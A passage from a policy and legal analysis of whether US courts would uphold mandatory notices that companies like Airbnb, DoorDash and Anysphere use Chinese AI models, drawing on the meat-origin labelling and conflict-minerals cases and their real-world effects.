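The panel reconsidered after the meat decision and reached the same result in August 2015, by two votes to one. It held that *Zauderer* applied to advertising and point-of-sale labels, not to a company's reports to its regulator. It added that the SEC had no good evidence that the statement would reduce the fighting, and that the wording was controversial. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented because he saw the statement as a factual disclosure about a product and thought *Zauderer* should cover it.

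### How the cases apply to a website notice

Compare two notices that Airbnb might have to post:

- "Our customer service assistant uses Qwen, a model developed by Alibaba in China. An American company runs it, and Alibaba receives no customer data."
- "This company uses Chinese AI."

The Qwen notice looks like the meat label. It describes a service that Airbnb offers, and Airbnb would have trouble disputing any of it. A notice beside the chat window would also be about as close to the point of sale as is possible for a chatbot. A court would probably uphold it if the agency had the statutory power to require it.

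The vaguer notice is closer to the conflict minerals statement. It is true, but it would lead many guests to think their messages go to China. In the meat case, Judge Williams left open the possibility that a required disclosure could be too one-sided or incomplete to fall under *Zauderer*, and Airbnb's lawyers would certainly quote that. But the notice doesn't accuse Airbnb of anything, so it is still much milder than telling customers that a product may have helped pay for a war.

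Where the notice appears could matter as much as its wording. Airbnb sells through its website, so a notice there might count as a kind of label. A notice about DoorDash's internal use of Kimi would look more like a report on how the company operates, and the government would probably need real evidence to defend it.

It is also unclear whether calling a model "Chinese" is a statement of fact. Congress defined the origin of meat by where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Nobody has written a similar definition for models, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Composer 2 is still Chinese after all of Anysphere's training. Unless the rule defined the word and required the notice to include the definition, Anysphere could argue that the government was forcing it to take a side in a dispute.

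#### The aim of discouraging use

The plan's reported aim of discouraging companies from using Chinese models makes it harder to defend, although it doesn't doom it.

The government needs almost no evidence that a notice works if the aim is to inform customers. Judge Williams made this point about meat. A label that states a steak's origin informs people of its origin, so the only question is whether the government has a good enough reason to want them informed. If the aim is to discourage use because the models are dangerous, a sceptical judge can also ask whether the notice would discourage companies and whether using fewer Chinese models would make anybody safer. The SEC lost partly because it couldn't answer questions like these.

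The government may still use true statements to discourage people from using a product. Cigarette warnings are meant to reduce smoking, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld a new set of graphic ones in 2024. But those warnings are backed by overwhelming evidence that cigarettes kill, while there is little evidence that Qwen harms Airbnb's guests when it runs on an American server.

The government could also defend a notice by relying on Kavanaugh's view of the meat case. If it can require origin labels on meat to help American ranchers, perhaps it can require them on models to help American labs. It would have to make that argument openly, and officials who keep describing Chinese models as a security threat might not want to admit to protectionism. Models also lack the long history of origin labelling that meat had.

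Officials would also take a legal risk by hiding their motive. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found that the Commerce Department's stated reason was contrived. If an agency justified the notice as consumer information, a challenger would cite the Reuters story. The story's three unnamed sources might persuade a judge to order the government to hand over its emails, though they wouldn't prove the agency's motive.

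The conflict minerals panel suggested that the SEC could have avoided most of the compelled-speech problem by collecting the facts from companies and publishing its own list of products. Treasury could try the same with Chinese models by combining IEEPA's reporting power with a public list. Airbnb would have to answer Treasury's questions, but it wouldn't have to speak to its guests on the government's behalf. The government would then have to defend the list's accuracy itself, which might make it more careful.

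### What the meat labels did

Origin labels on beef and pork became compulsory in 2009. USDA expected the labelling programme, which also covered other foods, to cost affected businesses about $2.6 billion in the first year, because companies had to track animals and keep meat from different countries apart.

Shoppers hardly reacted to the labels. A 2013 study by Mykel Taylor and Glynn Tonsor, agricultural economists at Kansas State University, compared supermarket purchases before and after the change and found no sign that the labels had altered demand for meat. Related research by Tonsor and colleagues found that the typical American didn't know the labelling law existed. USDA's April 2015 report to Congress also found little or no evidence of a measurable increase in demand for beef or pork.

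When researchers asked people to choose between hypothetical steaks, people said they would pay more for one with an American label. Those answers may not match what people actually buy, and polls about Chinese AI deserve the same suspicion. Many people would tell a pollster that they'd avoid a company that uses Qwen, then book a flat through that company anyway because they liked the flat.

The labels did change what businesses bought. The cheapest way for a packer to comply was to use only American animals, because it then didn't have to keep animals from different countries apart. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found that this gave packers an incentive to avoid Canadian and Mexican livestock, and in December 2015 it authorised the two countries to impose retaliatory tariffs worth about $1 billion a year. Within two weeks, Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork.

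So a label that shoppers ignored still hurt foreign producers badly enough for their governments to win a trade case over it.

### What the conflict minerals rule did

The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion to start complying with the conflict minerals rule, and then $207 million to $609 million a year. It also expected about 6,000 companies to file reports, but only 1,321 did in 2014, the first year. An official estimate of how many companies a notice on Chinese models would affect could also be far off.

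The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of those first reports. It estimated that 94% of the companies had investigated the source of their minerals in some depth, but 67% couldn't tell whether the minerals came from the Congo or a neighbouring country. None could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups, which is what Congress wanted to find out.

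Companies got somewhat better at tracing conflict minerals. GAO estimated that 30% of companies could reach a preliminary conclusion about origin in 2014, 49% in 2015 and 53% in 2017. Most of the improvement came in the first year, as companies learned whom to ask. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the more detailed part of the report, so the pressure to improve had eased by then.

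In October 2024 GAO reported that it had found no evidence that the rule reduced violence in eastern Congo, and that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. Some buyers had avoided the whole region instead of doing the difficult work of finding out which mines had links to armed groups. Miners with no such links lost business as a result.

### What carries over to AI models

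Consumers would probably react even less to an AI notice than they did to meat labels. A shopper can easily swap one steak for another, but an Airbnb guest is choosing a place to stay, and the model behind the help desk is a tiny part of that choice. People feel more strongly about China than about Canadian beef, so a few companies could still face a boycott, but most would probably get a week of criticism on social media at worst.

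Airbnb's case is a small test of whether publicity changes behaviour. The House chairmen publicly named the company in April, and it was still using Qwen in November, though it may have cut back. A notice on a web page would put less pressure on a company than attention from Congress. Anysphere may be more sensitive to publicity. It reportedly might drop Chinese models after the chairmen's report, and its customers are programmers whose employers have security departments.

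Businesses' reaction is the part of the meat story most likely to repeat. A company's lawyers may find it simpler to ban Chinese models than to keep a list, check every supplier and update the website. A ban is especially likely where the savings are small. The business in the earlier price comparison saves $6,240 a month by using Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of Claude Fable 5.2, and losing one corporate customer could easily cost more than that.

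Business customers can extend a disclosure rule's effects to their suppliers. Under the conflict minerals rule, listed companies sent questionnaires to their suppliers, who sent them to their own suppliers, so the rule affected many companies that never had to file. A bank worried about its own notice would send similar questionnaires to its software vendors. Some vendors would answer carefully, but others would lose the contract to a competitor who could tick "no Chinese models", whether or not the Chinese model was the safer choice for that job.

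Investors are harder to predict. One fund might ask a start-up to drop Kimi before investing, because a future buyer or government customer might object, while another might prefer Kimi's lower costs. The Chinese researchers who warned that disclosure would complicate financing gave no figures for how often this happens. It would be hard to measure, since a start-up that quietly switches models before a funding round leaves no public record.

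A company that chose its own AI model should find it easier to trace the model's origin than a phone maker does to trace its minerals. DoorDash's engineers can look up what they downloaded, whereas a phone maker may be many suppliers away from a mine. Smelters also mix ore from many places into metal that looks the same, while a record of a model's ancestry is easy to copy from one company to the next. But if a vendor has stripped or lost that record, a bank that buys from the vendor will have much the same difficulty as the phone maker.

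Some compulsory labels have worked well. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration began requiring food labels to state the amount of trans fat, an industrial fat that raises the risk of heart disease. Many manufacturers changed their recipes, and government researchers found that the level in white American adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Local bans and publicity also contributed to the fall.

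Food manufacturers could switch to other fats, as companies can now switch to other models. But the trans fat label gave the amount of a harmful ingredient, which a manufacturer could reduce by making the food healthier. A notice that a company uses a Chinese model gives no such number. Airbnb could move Qwen to a more secure host, test it thoroughly and add filters, and the notice would stay the same. The only way to remove it would be to drop the model, or to buy the same model through a vendor without asking which model the vendor uses.

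The conflict minerals rule required companies to make a reasonable inquiry into where their minerals came from, so they couldn't avoid the rule by staying ignorant. The D.C. Circuit left that duty in place when it struck down the required statement. Reuters' sources mentioned no such duty for AI models.
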